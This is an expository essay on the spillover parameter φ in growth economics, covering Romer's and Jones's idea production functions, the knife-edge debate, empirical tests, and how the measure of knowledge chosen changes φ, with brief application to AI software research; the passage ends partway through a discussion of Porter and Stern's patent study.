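# Does past knowledge help or hinder new research? The spillover parameter in growth models and in AI software

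## The idea production function and the two opposed effects of past knowledge

In growth economics, an idea production function is an equation for how much new knowledge a society produces in a year, given its existing knowledge and the effort it puts into research. The spillover parameter, φ, is the exponent on existing knowledge in that equation. It measures whether a larger stock of knowledge makes the next discovery easier or harder for the same researchers. Past discoveries can help because researchers can use earlier instruments and results, which economists call "standing on shoulders". They can also hinder, because the obvious discoveries were made first and the remaining ones take more work, which economists call "fishing out". Both effects can occur in the same field at once, and φ is their net effect.

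Paul Romer published the idea production function in 1990 in a form that amounts to φ = 1. Charles I. Jones generalized it in 1995 to allow other values of φ, and economists have argued since about which value fits the evidence. The parameter now matters for AI because machines may come to do part of the research. Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in producing ideas. When AI does research on AI software, φ enters the ratio r, which determines whether the resulting feedback loop would speed up or slow down.

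### Why knowledge belongs in the equation

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of a machine or an hour of a doctor's time rules out another's. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use the same idea at once without leaving less of it for others. In *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy. Someone found that a few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, keep children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each dose needs its own salt and water, but nobody has to rediscover the recipe.

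Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, illustrates the point with hard disk drives. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output of storage without any more engineering time. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time and designed a 30-megabyte drive as a result, the two factories would produce three times the original storage. Doubling all the inputs, including the design work, more than doubles the output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Increasing returns are also why income per person can depend on the total stock of ideas, whereas for computers or tractors it depends on the number per worker.

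The word "spillover" comes from a second use of the same design. In Romer's model, a patent on a widget stops other firms from making widgets, but other inventors can still read the patent and learn something that helps them with what Romer calls a wodget. The widget's inventor earns money from its manufacture but isn't paid for what others learn from the patent. The research equation therefore includes the whole stock of knowledge, which every researcher can use for free, whoever owns the patents.

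### What A and R stand for

A is the stock of knowledge. In Romer's theory it is a count of designs, but nobody can count the ideas in a real economy, so economists usually infer its growth from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year while capital grows by 3 per cent and labour by 1.5 per cent. If capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds, each contributes 1 percentage point of output growth, and the remaining 1 point is TFP growth. Jones uses that residual to estimate the growth rate of A. The estimate is rough because TFP also includes anything else that raises output without adding measured inputs, and the estimated value of φ depends on which measure of A is used.

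Research effort, R, may be a head count of researchers or a count adjusted for their skill. Romer used human capital, meaning accumulated education and training. By that measure, an engineer working today contributes the same amount to R as one who trained for as long a century ago, and if today's engineer gets more done, the difference shows up in A. As Jones notes, growth in Luxembourg and Singapore does not depend only on ideas produced there, so the equation suits the world, or the group of countries at the technological frontier, much better than it suits a small economy.

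### From Romer's function to Jones's

Romer assumed that each researcher's output of new designs is proportional to the existing stock of designs. Summed over all researchers, with dA/dt for new knowledge per year and θ for a constant that sets the general productivity of research, this gives

dA/dt = θ·A·R

The equation contains two substantive claims, that more research effort yields more designs and that a larger stock of knowledge makes each researcher more productive. But Romer chose the exact proportionality largely for analytical convenience, and he wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing, and he thought it was an empirical question, which this kind of theory could not resolve, whether they eventually would.

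Dividing both sides by A turns the function into a statement about growth rates: g_A = θ·R, where g_A is the growth rate of knowledge. A constant number of researchers then sustains constant growth forever, which is what economists mean by fully endogenous growth. Twice as many researchers would also mean twice the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that implication inconsistent with the time series from industrialised economies and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. In its general form the function is

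dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ

Romer's function is the case in which both exponents equal 1. The spillover parameter φ is an elasticity, so if the stock of knowledge rises by 1 per cent and research effort does not change, new knowledge per year changes by φ per cent. The parallel-effort parameter λ is the corresponding elasticity for research effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the new knowledge produced that year if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives duplication as the reason to expect λ to be below 1, since two laboratories that race to the same result produce one result between them. Economists call this stepping on toes. It occurs among people working at the same time, while φ measures the effect of earlier work, so a field may well have both a lot of duplication and a high φ.

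Some of the literature replaces φ with β = 1 − φ. Dividing the general function by A gives

g_A = θ·A^(−β)·R^λ

and β then measures how fast proportional improvements get harder as knowledge grows. Jones admits to going back and forth between the two versions in his own papers. The β version is natural where an idea means a fixed percentage improvement, as in "quality ladder" models, in which each innovation is one more rung. The φ version has the advantage that its sign shows which of the two opposed effects is winning.

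Jones illustrates the fishing-out effect with a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. One reply is that the pond of ideas is vast. Twenty steps in the assembly of a computer chip can come in about 10^18 different orders, and someone who had tried one order every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. Jones also quotes the economist George Akerlof's response to a similar calculation: "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" Akerlof's question is the right one for φ, because the number of possible combinations hardly matters if the useful ones quickly become rare, or if those that remain are harder to recognise.

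### What each value of φ implies

If the stock of knowledge doubles and the number of researchers stays the same, new knowledge per year is multiplied by 2^φ. The growth rate is new knowledge per year divided by the stock, which has doubled, so the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(φ−1). The last column of the table is calculated for a constant number of researchers over a century, starting with a stock of 1 that initially grows by 2 per cent a year.

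| φ | New knowledge per year after A doubles | Growth rate after A doubles | Stock after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | × 0.5 | × 0.25 | 2.24 |
| 0 | × 1 | × 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 4 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | infinite |

The century figures come from solving the equation with R fixed. If the initial growth rate is g₀, the stock grows by a factor of [1 + (1 − φ)·g₀·t]^(1/(1−φ)) after t years. This approaches exponential growth as φ approaches 1.

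When φ is below 0, past knowledge hinders research on balance. At φ = −1, each doubling of the stock halves what the same people discover in a year. Discovery never stops, though, and the stock still more than doubles over the century. At φ = 0, past knowledge makes no net difference, and a fixed research staff adds the same amount every year, so the stock grows linearly. When φ is between 0 and 1, the staff adds more each year than the year before, but these additions grow more slowly than the stock, so the stock's growth rate falls.

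At φ = 1, additions to knowledge rise in proportion to the existing stock, A, and growth is exponential. Above 1, they rise more than proportionally, so each increase in A also raises the growth rate. Taken literally, the equation then implies infinite knowledge at a finite date, which is year 100 if φ = 1.5 and growth starts at 2 per cent a year. Jones's 2004 model excludes such values by assumption. Elsewhere, they are best read as a sign that growth accelerates over some range, after which another limit must constrain it.

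### Two thresholds

The behaviour in the table changes at two values of φ, which are easy to confuse. The first, φ = 0, separates fishing-out from standing on shoulders. At the second, φ = 1, the effect of knowledge on research productivity changes sign. Research productivity is the growth rate of knowledge divided by research effort, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues built their account of economic growth on it. Growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers, and in their data research productivity falls while the number of researchers rises.

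The general function gives research productivity as θ·A^(φ−1)·R^(λ−1). The exponent on A is negative whenever φ is below 1, even if φ is positive. If φ = 0.5 and the stock of knowledge doubles, each researcher produces 41 per cent more new knowledge a year, while research productivity falls by 29 per cent.

Two cases that Jones takes from Bloom and colleagues fall on opposite sides of the lower threshold, φ = 0. For computer chips he reports a β of about 0.2, which makes φ about 0.8. Doubling the density of transistors took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen a long way, but on this estimate earlier knowledge was still helping chip designers to produce more. For the American economy as a whole he gives a β of about 3, which makes φ about −2 if λ is 1. He observes that even unit improvements in productivity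 have become harder to achieve there. The claim that ideas are getting harder to find therefore has a weak sense, in which the next 1 per cent improvement takes more research effort than the last (φ below 1), and a strong sense, in which the next unit improvement does (φ below 0).

Much apparent disagreement comes from this difference. In *Are ideas being fished out?*, Klüppel and Knott estimated the function for US firms and found that the production of new knowledge increases with the existing stock. They concluded that fishing-out appears unable to explain the decline in research productivity. That follows if fishing-out is defined strictly as φ below 0, because their result puts φ above 0. But a φ between 0 and 1 would still make research productivity fall as knowledge accumulates, even without fishing-out. Falling research productivity also does not prove that φ is below 1. If λ is below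 1, adding researchers lowers research productivity through duplicated work, regardless of the effect of past knowledge.

### Growth in the long run

So far the number of researchers has stayed fixed, which in modern economies it has not. On a balanced growth path, knowledge and research effort each grow at a constant rate, and the relation between the two rates follows from the function in three steps. The growth rate of knowledge is

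g_A = θ·A^(φ−1)·R^λ

Taking logarithms gives

ln g_A = ln θ − (1 − φ)·ln A + λ·ln R

The derivative of a logarithm with respect to time is a growth rate, so differentiating gives

growth rate of g_A = −(1 − φ)·g_A + λ·g_R

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The first term on the right is the drag from a larger stock of knowledge and the second is the push from a growing research workforce. On a balanced path g_A is constant, the left side is zero, and

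g_A = λ·g_R/(1 − φ) = λ·g_R/β

As long as φ is below 1 and research effort grows steadily, knowledge growth tends towards this rate. Growth slows when it is above this rate, because the growing stock of knowledge then lowers the growth rate by more than rising research effort raises it, and speeds up when it is below. At φ = 1, the growing stock no longer slows growth, so any steady increase in research effort makes the growth rate climb without limit, and a balanced path exists only if research effort is constant.

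If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year and λ is 1, knowledge grows in the long run by 8 per cent a year when φ is 0.5, by 4 per cent when φ is 0, and by 2 per cent when φ is −1. Fishing-out is therefore compatible with steady exponential growth, provided that research effort keeps growing. If research effort stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge falls towards zero for any φ below 1, though the stock of knowledge keeps rising. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on something outside the research process.

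In the standard version, R grows because the population grows. If a constant share of the workforce does research, R can grow only as fast as the workforce, and with λ at 1 the formula becomes g_A = n/(1 − φ), where n is the rate of population growth. Jones traces the result to Edmund Phelps in 1966 and William Nordhaus in 1969. Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result". The share of people in research does not appear in the formula, so a country that doubles the share grows faster for a time and then returns to the old rate. Its level of knowledge remains higher than it would otherwise have been, by a factor of 2^(λ/(1−φ)). With λ at 1, this factor is 4 if φ is 0.5, but only 1.41 if φ is −1. In Romer's version, the same policy would permanently double the growth rate.

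The formula describes an economy in its long-run steady state, which the United States has not reached. In Jones's accounting, population growth contributed only around 20 per cent of American growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from rising education, better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research worldwide, none of which can continue forever. Inferring φ from the formula therefore requires the actual growth rate of research effort. Even then, the growth rates of knowledge and research effort give only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), not φ itself. Suppose that knowledge has grown half as fast as research effort over a long period, so that the ratio is 0.5. The same history then fits fishing-out (φ = −1) if λ is 1, φ = 0 if λ is 0.5, and standing on shoulders (φ = 0.5) if λ is 0.25.

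## Why Romer's value of one is called a knife edge

Romer's main result, constant growth from a constant number of researchers, requires φ to equal exactly 1. Critics call that value a knife edge because, with the same number of researchers, growth slows toward zero if φ is below 1 and accelerates without limit if φ is above 1. They also argue that no known feature of research would make φ exactly 1 rather than 0.97 or 1.02, so a theory that assumes φ = 1 would explain steady growth by a coincidence.

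Defenders of φ = 1 accept the algebra but offer mechanisms that would produce that value. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, describe two. In quality-ladder models, every innovation improves a product by the same percentage, and φ is 1 if each improvement takes as much research as the last, which is the point in dispute. The second mechanism is an offset. More advanced technology is more complex, which raises the cost of a given rate of innovation, but technical progress also gives laboratories better equipment and more productive staff. The two effects cancel along a balanced growth path because the models assume that the cost of an innovation rises in exact proportion to productivity, so this mechanism also depends on assuming an exact value.

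### A century and a millennium

The harm done by a small departure from 1 depends on the length of time. With researchers fixed and an initial growth rate g₀, the growth rate after t years is

g_A = g₀/[1 + (1 − φ)·g₀·t]

The table applies this to an initial rate of 2 per cent a year.

| φ | Growth rate after 100 years | Growth rate after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.29% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.18% |
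| 0.95 | 1.8% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.05 | 2.2% | infinite (at year 1,000) |
| 1.5 | infinite (at year 100) | – |

At φ = 0.95, growth falls only to 1.8 per cent after a century and takes a thousand years to halve. At φ = 1.05, growth would take a thousand years to explode. After a century, the stock of knowledge is 6.7 times its original size at φ = 0.95, 7.4 times at 1 and 8.2 times at 1.05. Differences of that size would be hard to detect in a measure as rough as TFP. Values further from 1 do matter within a century, since growth halves in that time at φ = 0.5 and explodes at φ = 1.5.

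So the knife-edge objection is decisive only against claims about growth forever. An economist who uses Romer's model for the next fifty years doesn't need φ to be exactly 1, because a value close to 1 works nearly as well. No estimate could show that φ is exactly 1, because every estimate has a margin of error. Ha and Howitt cite a study by Ulku of 41 countries between 1981 and 1997 that put the returns to knowledge almost exactly at 1, but its margin of error includes values below 1, which imply fading growth, and values above 1, which imply explosive growth. Evidence that φ is far from 1 would damage Romer's model much more than the knife-edge objection does.

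### The scale effect

In Romer's equation the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. If a fixed share of the labour force does research, growth is also proportional to population, which economists call the scale effect. Doubling the population should then double the growth rate of income per person. The increase could be even greater, because a larger economy raises the return to research and draws a larger share of people into it. Two economies that open up to each other should both grow permanently faster, provided their researchers work on different things. If population grows exponentially, the growth rate should too. Abdih and Joutz (2006) note that the predicted effect of more researchers depends critically on strong positive spillovers, so evidence on the scale effect is also evidence on φ.

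Comparing large countries with small ones is a poor test, because ideas cross borders. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, looked at changes over time instead. He reasoned that if a variable permanently affects growth, a large and lasting change in it must cause a large and lasting change in growth, unless something else happens to cancel the effect.

American growth had barely changed, averaging 1.81 per cent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 per cent from 1929 to 1987. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 per cent too high. In Japan, Germany, Italy and a few other rich countries, growth jumped after the Second World War and then declined, a pattern Jones attributed to recovery from wartime destruction. He therefore confined his tests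 to the years after 1950.

Meanwhile, research effort had risen sharply. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. The number also rose strongly in France and Germany, and real R&D spending followed a similar pattern. Yet TFP growth had no distinct trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan. When Jones regressed TFP growth on the number of researchers, the long-run response was zero or negative.

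Jones argued that his result holds even though an American firm can use a French discovery, because researcher numbers rose in all four countries and adding them together does not change the result. Something else could have slowed growth by exactly as much as research raised it, but research effort rose exponentially, so the drag would have had to grow exponentially too. Jones called that sort of defense "intellectually unpleasant".

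This evidence rules out φ = 1 and many values below it. Suppose that λ is 1, that knowledge initially grows at 2 per cent a year, and that research effort rises fivefold over 37 years. Growth would climb to 10 per cent at φ = 1, to about 9 per cent at φ = 0.95 and to about 5 per cent at φ = 0.5. It would stay near 2 per cent only if φ were around −1. A φ of 0.95 therefore avoids the knife edge but fits the post-war record hardly better than Romer's value.

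The calculation depends heavily on λ, however. If duplication is so common that λ is 0.25, the same fivefold rise lifts growth only from 2 to 3 per cent, even at φ = 1. Jones's data on income growth can't rule out a change of that size, because his 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in average American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. But a low λ only slows the predicted acceleration, so φ = 1 becomes harder to believe the longer research effort rises without income growth accelerating.

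Jones's own solution was to let φ fall below 1. Research subsidies then no longer change the long-run growth rate, which many growth theorists did not want to accept because much of the appeal of Romer's theory was the hope of explaining growth by policy. Jones thought the data might require this conclusion, because nothing in a century of American history appeared to have changed the growth rate permanently.

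### More researchers, more products

Other theorists accepted Jones's evidence but kept φ at 1. Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* came first, and Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Peter Howitt followed with related models in 1998 and 1999. They argued that a larger economy also has more kinds of product, and that each kind needs its own research. Economists call this product proliferation and often call the models Schumpeterian.

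Take an economy with 1,000 researchers and 100 product lines, so that ten people work on each. If the population doubles, there are 2,000 researchers, but more people also start firms with new products, and the number of lines rises to 200. Each line still has ten researchers and improves at the same rate as before. With Q for the number of product lines, the growth rate of knowledge becomes

g_A = θ·(R/Q)^λ

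If Q rises in proportion to population, R/Q depends only on the share of people who do research. The scale effect disappears, and a country can sustain constant growth with a constant research share, whether or not its population grows. A subsidy that permanently raises the research share also raises growth permanently. Within each product line, past knowledge helps as much as in Romer's model.

These models assume φ = 1 within each product line, so evidence from single products can test them directly. Ha and Howitt cite work by Laincz and Peretto, who used R&D staff per business establishment between 1964 and 2001 to approximate research per product line. In these models, research per line should not rise while growth is steady, and Laincz and Peretto's data agreed. However, an establishment isn't a product line, and when Bloom and colleagues followed particular technologies, such as computer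 chips, they found that research effort rose steeply while the rate of progress did not. Jones writes that they did the study partly to test the assumption that φ = 1 within a product line.

### A second exact condition

Jones replied in 1999 with a model that contains the new theories as a special case. Let the number of product lines be Q = L^κ, where L is population and κ (kappa) is the percentage by which the number of lines rises when population rises by 1 per cent. The growth rate is then

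g_A = θ·A^(φ−1)·(R/L^κ)^λ

In Jones's original model κ is 0 and φ is below 1. The product-line models need φ = 1 and κ = 1. If φ is 1 but κ is slightly below 1, research per line rises with population and the scale effect comes back. If κ is slightly above 1, growth declines as population rises. In *Growth and Ideas* Jones called this pair of requirements a "double knife-edge". When both φ and κ are below 1, there is a balanced growth path on which

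g_A = λ·(1 − κ)·n/(1 − φ)

where n is again population growth. Partial dilution of research therefore lowers long-run growth without cutting its tie to population.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the second condition. Suppose φ and λ are both 1, population grows by 1 per cent a year, and knowledge initially grows by 2 per cent a year. If κ is 0.9, knowledge growth rises to 2.2 per cent after a century and 5.4 per cent after a thousand years. If κ is 1.1, it falls to 1.8 per cent and then 0.7 per cent. So narrowly missing this condition also changes growth little over a century. It matters much more whether the number of product lines really grows about as fast as population.

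Ha and Howitt defended exact values as a strength. A theory that fixes φ and κ in advance has fewer free parameters, so the data can refute it more easily, whereas defenders of a semi-endogenous model can adjust φ or appeal to a long transition when the data don't fit. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that exact values are arbitrary, but only if the theory does well in tests.

### Linear equations elsewhere

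One objection to Jones is that he only moved the knife edge from ideas to people. His model grows exponentially because population does, and population grows exponentially because its equation, dL/dt = n·L, has an exponent of exactly 1 on L. If L were replaced with L^0.95, population growth would fade, just as knowledge growth does at φ = 0.95. Jones, in *Population and Ideas*, and Growiec, in a 2007 article, both discuss the more general claim that every model of lasting exponential growth contains a linear equation like this one.

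Jones gives two answers. First, one can take population growth as a historical fact and work out what it implies for income. Second, he argues that reproduction is linear by nature and research is not. New organisms come from existing ones, so their number is proportional to the number of parents. Some bacteria, for example, double every 20 minutes while nutrients last. Research has no comparable mechanism that makes the number of new ideas proportional to the number of existing ones.

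Jones applies the same standard to Robert Lucas's 1988 model, which makes human capital the source of growth. An exponent of 1 in that model means that a child whose parents have twice as much human capital learns twice as much in each hour of school. Jones sees essentially no evidence that the effect is proportional, though better-educated parents may well help.

The biological argument supports an exponent of 1, but it does not guarantee a constant growth rate n. Bacteria run out of nutrients, and people choose to have fewer children. Jones lists slowing or even negative population growth among the reasons why economic growth may decline. His theory therefore predicts only that economic growth lasts as long as research effort keeps growing. This is a weaker claim than Romer's, so it depends less on exact parameter values.

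### Tests between the two families

In semi-endogenous models, growth continues only if research effort keeps rising, whereas in product-line models a constant research share is enough. Ha and Howitt compared the two requirements with American data for the second half of the twentieth century. TFP growth averaged 1.4 per cent a year, with no significant trend. The number of researchers kept rising, both in the United States and in the G5 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain), but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds. American spending on R&D stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent of GDP from 1957 to 2000. Productivity growth therefore held steady while the research share stayed roughly constant and the growth of research effort slowed, which fits the product-line models.

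Ha and Howitt also tested for long-run relationships. Two series that drift upwards are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them keeps returning to the same level. When productivity growth is steady, semi-endogenous theory implies that the logarithm of TFP and the logarithm of research effort are cointegrated. Ha and Howitt found no sign of this with any of their three measures of effort. Product-line theory implies that research effort relative to the size of the economy should keep returning to a stable level, and all seven of their measures passed that test.

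In a third exercise, they fitted each model to data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity up to 2000, using the actual research figures for the later years. The semi-endogenous model's errors were almost twice as large on average. It kept forecasting a slowdown in years when productivity growth was rising.

The strength of this evidence depends a good deal on how the research share is measured. R&D spending as a share of GDP had no significant trend, but researchers as a share of employment rose significantly. Jones (2002) calculates that the fraction of American workers in R&D tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75 per cent. In a product-line model with λ at 1, tripling the share would triple growth, but growth did not triple.

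The trends also depend on whether space and defence research is counted. It expanded rapidly in the 1950s and early 1960s, and without it the growth rate of American researcher numbers has no significant downward trend, while the R&D share of GDP climbs. Ha and Howitt concede that the civilian trends would favour semi-endogenous theory. They object to leaving defence out because much of the computer and aeronautics industries grew out of military research, and they report that their cointegration and forecasting results hold without it. But the rising civilian share of GDP also passed their test for returning to a stable level. They attribute this to slow convergence, which may be right, though a test that a steadily rising series can pass is not very demanding.

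Ha and Howitt's attempts to fit the models to the whole period also show that half a century of aggregate data provides little information about φ. The semi-endogenous model fitted best with φ at −4.9 and λ at 1. When they required it to match productivity in both the first and the last year, the best fit moved to φ = 1, with λ at 0.07. Neither family of models fitted much better than a straight line. When they estimated Jones's more general model, every estimate of κ was above 1. Taken literally, the estimates also put φ above 1, which supports neither side. Ha and Howitt note that many of these estimates are imprecise and compatible with φ = 1.

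They allow that the whole half-century may have been a transition, too short to reveal the long-run relationships. Jones later calculated that if growth starts at 2 per cent and is heading for 1 per cent, it falls halfway in 14 years when φ is −2, in 41 years when φ is 0 and in about 200 years when φ is 0.8. Slower growth in research effort without slower productivity growth is therefore hard to reconcile with a strongly negative φ, but much easier to reconcile with a φ not far below 1. The fivefold rise in the number of American researchers instead suggests a low φ. A semi-endogenous model can fit both facts with a high φ if λ is low, or if research is partly spread over new products.

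Later work moved from American data to panels of countries. Madsen (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, tested the idea production function with international data. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, credits Madsen with an equation that lets the two theories compete directly. It explains the growth of knowledge by the research share and by the growth of research effort:

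g_A = c + ρ₁·ln(R/Q) + ρ₂·g_R

Here c is a constant. If the product-line models are right, ρ₁ is positive. If the semi-endogenous models are right, ρ₁ is zero and ρ₂ is positive.

Herzer reviewed 17 studies that tested the theories against each other and found much support for the product-line side. James Ang and Madsen, for example, studied the production of new knowledge in six Asian economies from 1953 to 2006 and estimated a φ very close to 1. They also found that the research share mattered but the absolute amount of research did not. Studies of OECD countries by Furman and colleagues and by Luintel and Khan, and one of American industries by Venturini, suggested Jones's intermediate case, with φ below 1 in many estimates and research only partly diluted.

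In Herzer's view, all 17 studies have at least one serious flaw. Some treat patents as knowledge. Some regress one drifting series on another, which can produce a convincing relationship between unrelated variables. Some fill gaps in the researcher counts by interpolation, as Ha and Howitt did for the G5 before 1965. Tests of whether the research share returns to a stable level can find too often that it does if they allow for too few past years. A positive effect of the research share also doesn't rule out the intermediate model, which implies the same effect unless the equation includes the size of the economy.

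Herzer then ran his own tests for 1980 to 2014, on the United States and separately on a panel of 19 other OECD countries. He measured knowledge by TFP and the size of the economy by employment, and he used researcher counts without interpolated years. He reports strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth in both the United States and the panel. The different period may matter as much as the different method. Ha and Howitt's data end in 2000, during a productivity revival that counted against any forecast of a slowdown, and Jones dates the slowdown in American growth to around 2003.

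## How the measure of knowledge changes the spillover parameter

Herzer's objection to studies that treat patents as knowledge concerns the value of the spillover parameter as well as the quality of the data. The parameter is an exponent on the stock of knowledge, so its value depends on how an economist measures that stock. An economist can measure the same discoveries in two different units and find standing on shoulders with one and fishing-out with the other.

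In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) call even the question "What are the units of ideas?" troublesome. By convention, they define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage on average, so a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

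### From one unit to another

Suppose one economist measures knowledge by the number of ideas, A, and another measures it by productivity, B = A^σ, where σ (sigma) is a positive constant. Jones uses this conversion in his simplest model, where output per production worker equals A^σ.

The growth rate of B is σ times the growth rate of A, so

g_B = σ·θ·A^(−β)·R^λ

Replacing A with B^(1/σ) gives

g_B = σ·θ·B^(−β/σ)·R^λ

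This idea production function has the same form as before. The exponent on research effort is still λ, but the constant in front is different, β has become β/σ, and φ has become 1 − (1 − φ)/σ.

Suppose a field has φ = 0.5 when knowledge is measured by A. If we measure knowledge by B = A^(1/4) instead, β rises from 0.5 to 2 and φ falls from 0.5 to −1. The table shows this field as A rises sixteenfold while the number of researchers stays the same.

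| | Measured by A | Measured by B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of knowledge | × 16 | × 2 |
| New knowledge per year | × 4 | × 0.5 |
| Growth rate of knowledge | × 0.25 | × 0.25 |
| φ | 0.5 | −1 |

Each researcher now produces four times as much as before if we measure A, but half as much if we measure B. Both results are correct, and the growth rate has fallen by three quarters under either measure.

Changing the unit therefore doesn't affect whether φ is below, at or above 1, because dividing β by a positive number leaves it negative, zero or positive as before. The sign of φ can change, though. Whether the next 1 per cent improvement takes more research than the last doesn't depend on which of the two measures one uses, but the claim that the next unit takes more research is meaningless until someone specifies the unit.

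Changing the unit of knowledge doesn't affect forecasts of income either. In Jones's simplest model, income per person grows in the long run at σ·λ·g_R/(1 − φ), and the new unit changes σ and φ in ways that offset each other. But it changes the feedback parameter r = λ/β to σ·r. In the example, with λ at 1, r falls from 2 to 0.5, crossing the threshold of 1. For AI, that threshold therefore has meaning only in a unit that tracks the effective number of AI researchers.

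The conversion can change φ a lot in ordinary growth models. In a richer model by Jones, A counts the designs for different capital goods, and σ depends on capital's exponent in production and on how easily firms can substitute one capital good for another. If that exponent is one third and the elasticity of substitution is 3, σ is one sixth. A φ of 0.5 in designs then becomes −2 in productivity, which is about the value Jones gives for the American economy when λ is 1. His figure is therefore compatible with past designs helping later designers considerably.

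### When the conversion is a logarithm

Changing the measure of knowledge can change whether φ is below 1, unless one measure is a power of the other. Jones notes that in the quality-ladder models, each researcher produces a constant number of ideas, but the ideas get bigger because each raises productivity by the same proportion. In these models, φ is 0 if knowledge is measured by the number of ideas and 1 if it is measured by productivity.

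In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers report its strength in Elo points, the rating scale used for chess players. They converted ratings into software efficiency, the saving in computation at a given strength, using an exponential formula in which each gain of about 99 points doubles efficiency. If a team of fixed size added 50 points every year, φ would be 0 with knowledge measured in rating points and 1 with knowledge measured as efficiency.

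Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing between a measure, its logarithm and its exponential by picking the one that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. This rule would favour efficiency over Elo points if exponential growth in effort kept producing steady gains in rating. But the rule does not determine σ, because if a measure grows exponentially, so does its square root.

Bloom and colleagues relate the level of research effort to the growth of a logarithm. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on their paper, asks why this specification should be the benchmark. The best defence is that people care about exponential growth in living standards. That is a good reason to measure productivity this way when studying income, but it doesn't show that the resulting φ describes how researchers build on earlier work.

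### The measures in use

A patent count has an obvious unit, but a minor improvement and a major invention both count as one. Erdil and colleagues warn that a change in intellectual property rules can alter the number of patents without much change in research.

*Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) surveys the published estimates of the spillover and uses regression to explain why they differ. Its working-paper version, *The Production of Knowledge*, reports that estimates tend to be higher when patents measure knowledge. A change of unit alone could produce that pattern. If the patent stock grows faster than productivity, σ is below 1, and any φ that is below 1 when knowledge is measured in patents is lower still when it is measured in productivity.

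TFP is closer to what matters for income, but estimates of it depend on how economists measure education, the shares of income they assign to capital and labour, and the output figures. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of TFP growth in China after 1978, one of about 3.6 per cent a year and another near zero. Some TFP growth may also come from moving workers and capital to better uses. Subtracting this part leaves less growth to attribute to ideas, so the same history of research effort implies a higher β.

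Crop yields and transistor density are physical quantities, so they avoid most of these problems. Bloom and colleagues used yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and counted only research directed at raising them, such as breeding and crop protection. For chips they used the number of transistors, but mention computing performance per watt and the cost of information technology as alternatives. Each of these measures would have its own growth rate and therefore its own β.

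The choice of measure affects the comparison between chips, with a β of about 0.2, and the American economy, with a β of about 3. Transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year, many times faster than TFP. If each doubling of density raised the productivity of people who use chips by about 5 per cent, σ would be about one fifteenth, and the β for chips, measured in productivity, would also be 3. Past knowledge helped chip designers add transistors, but it may not have helped them add economic value. The rate at which research productivity fell does not depend on σ, and it was somewhat higher for chips (6.8 per cent a year since 1971) than for the economy (5.1 per cent a year since the 1930s).

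Bloom and colleagues measure the output of research on cancer and heart disease in years of life saved. They report no β for these cases because its value would depend on the units.

Algorithmic efficiency, the usual measure for AI software, is inferred, like TFP. Researchers either fix a benchmark and a score and track how much computation reaching it takes, or fit a statistical model that separates the effects of better software from those of greater resources. Erdil and colleagues find neither approach completely satisfactory. An innovation may save more computation in a large system than in a small one, and a narrow benchmark may become easier much faster than a broad one. A single efficiency figure averages over these differences, so a different choice of tasks or scale could give a different φ.

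### Porter and Stern's patents

Michael Porter and Scott Stern (2000) offered some of the most direct evidence for Romer's value of 1, but their results are hard to interpret because the estimate changes so much depending on whether knowledge is measured by patents or productivity. They studied 17 OECD countries between 1973 and 1993. They measured new knowledge by the number of American patents granted to organisations in each country, on average about 2,000 a year. An invention must be new to the world to receive an American patent, and a patent cost a foreign applicant around $100,000, which discouraged trivial claims.

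For research effort they used the number of full-time-equivalent scientists and engineers in R&D. For the stock of knowledge they added up the country's own earlier American patents. Their main equation, in the notation used here, was

ln(patents three years later) = country effect + year effect + λ·ln R + φ·ln(patent stock)

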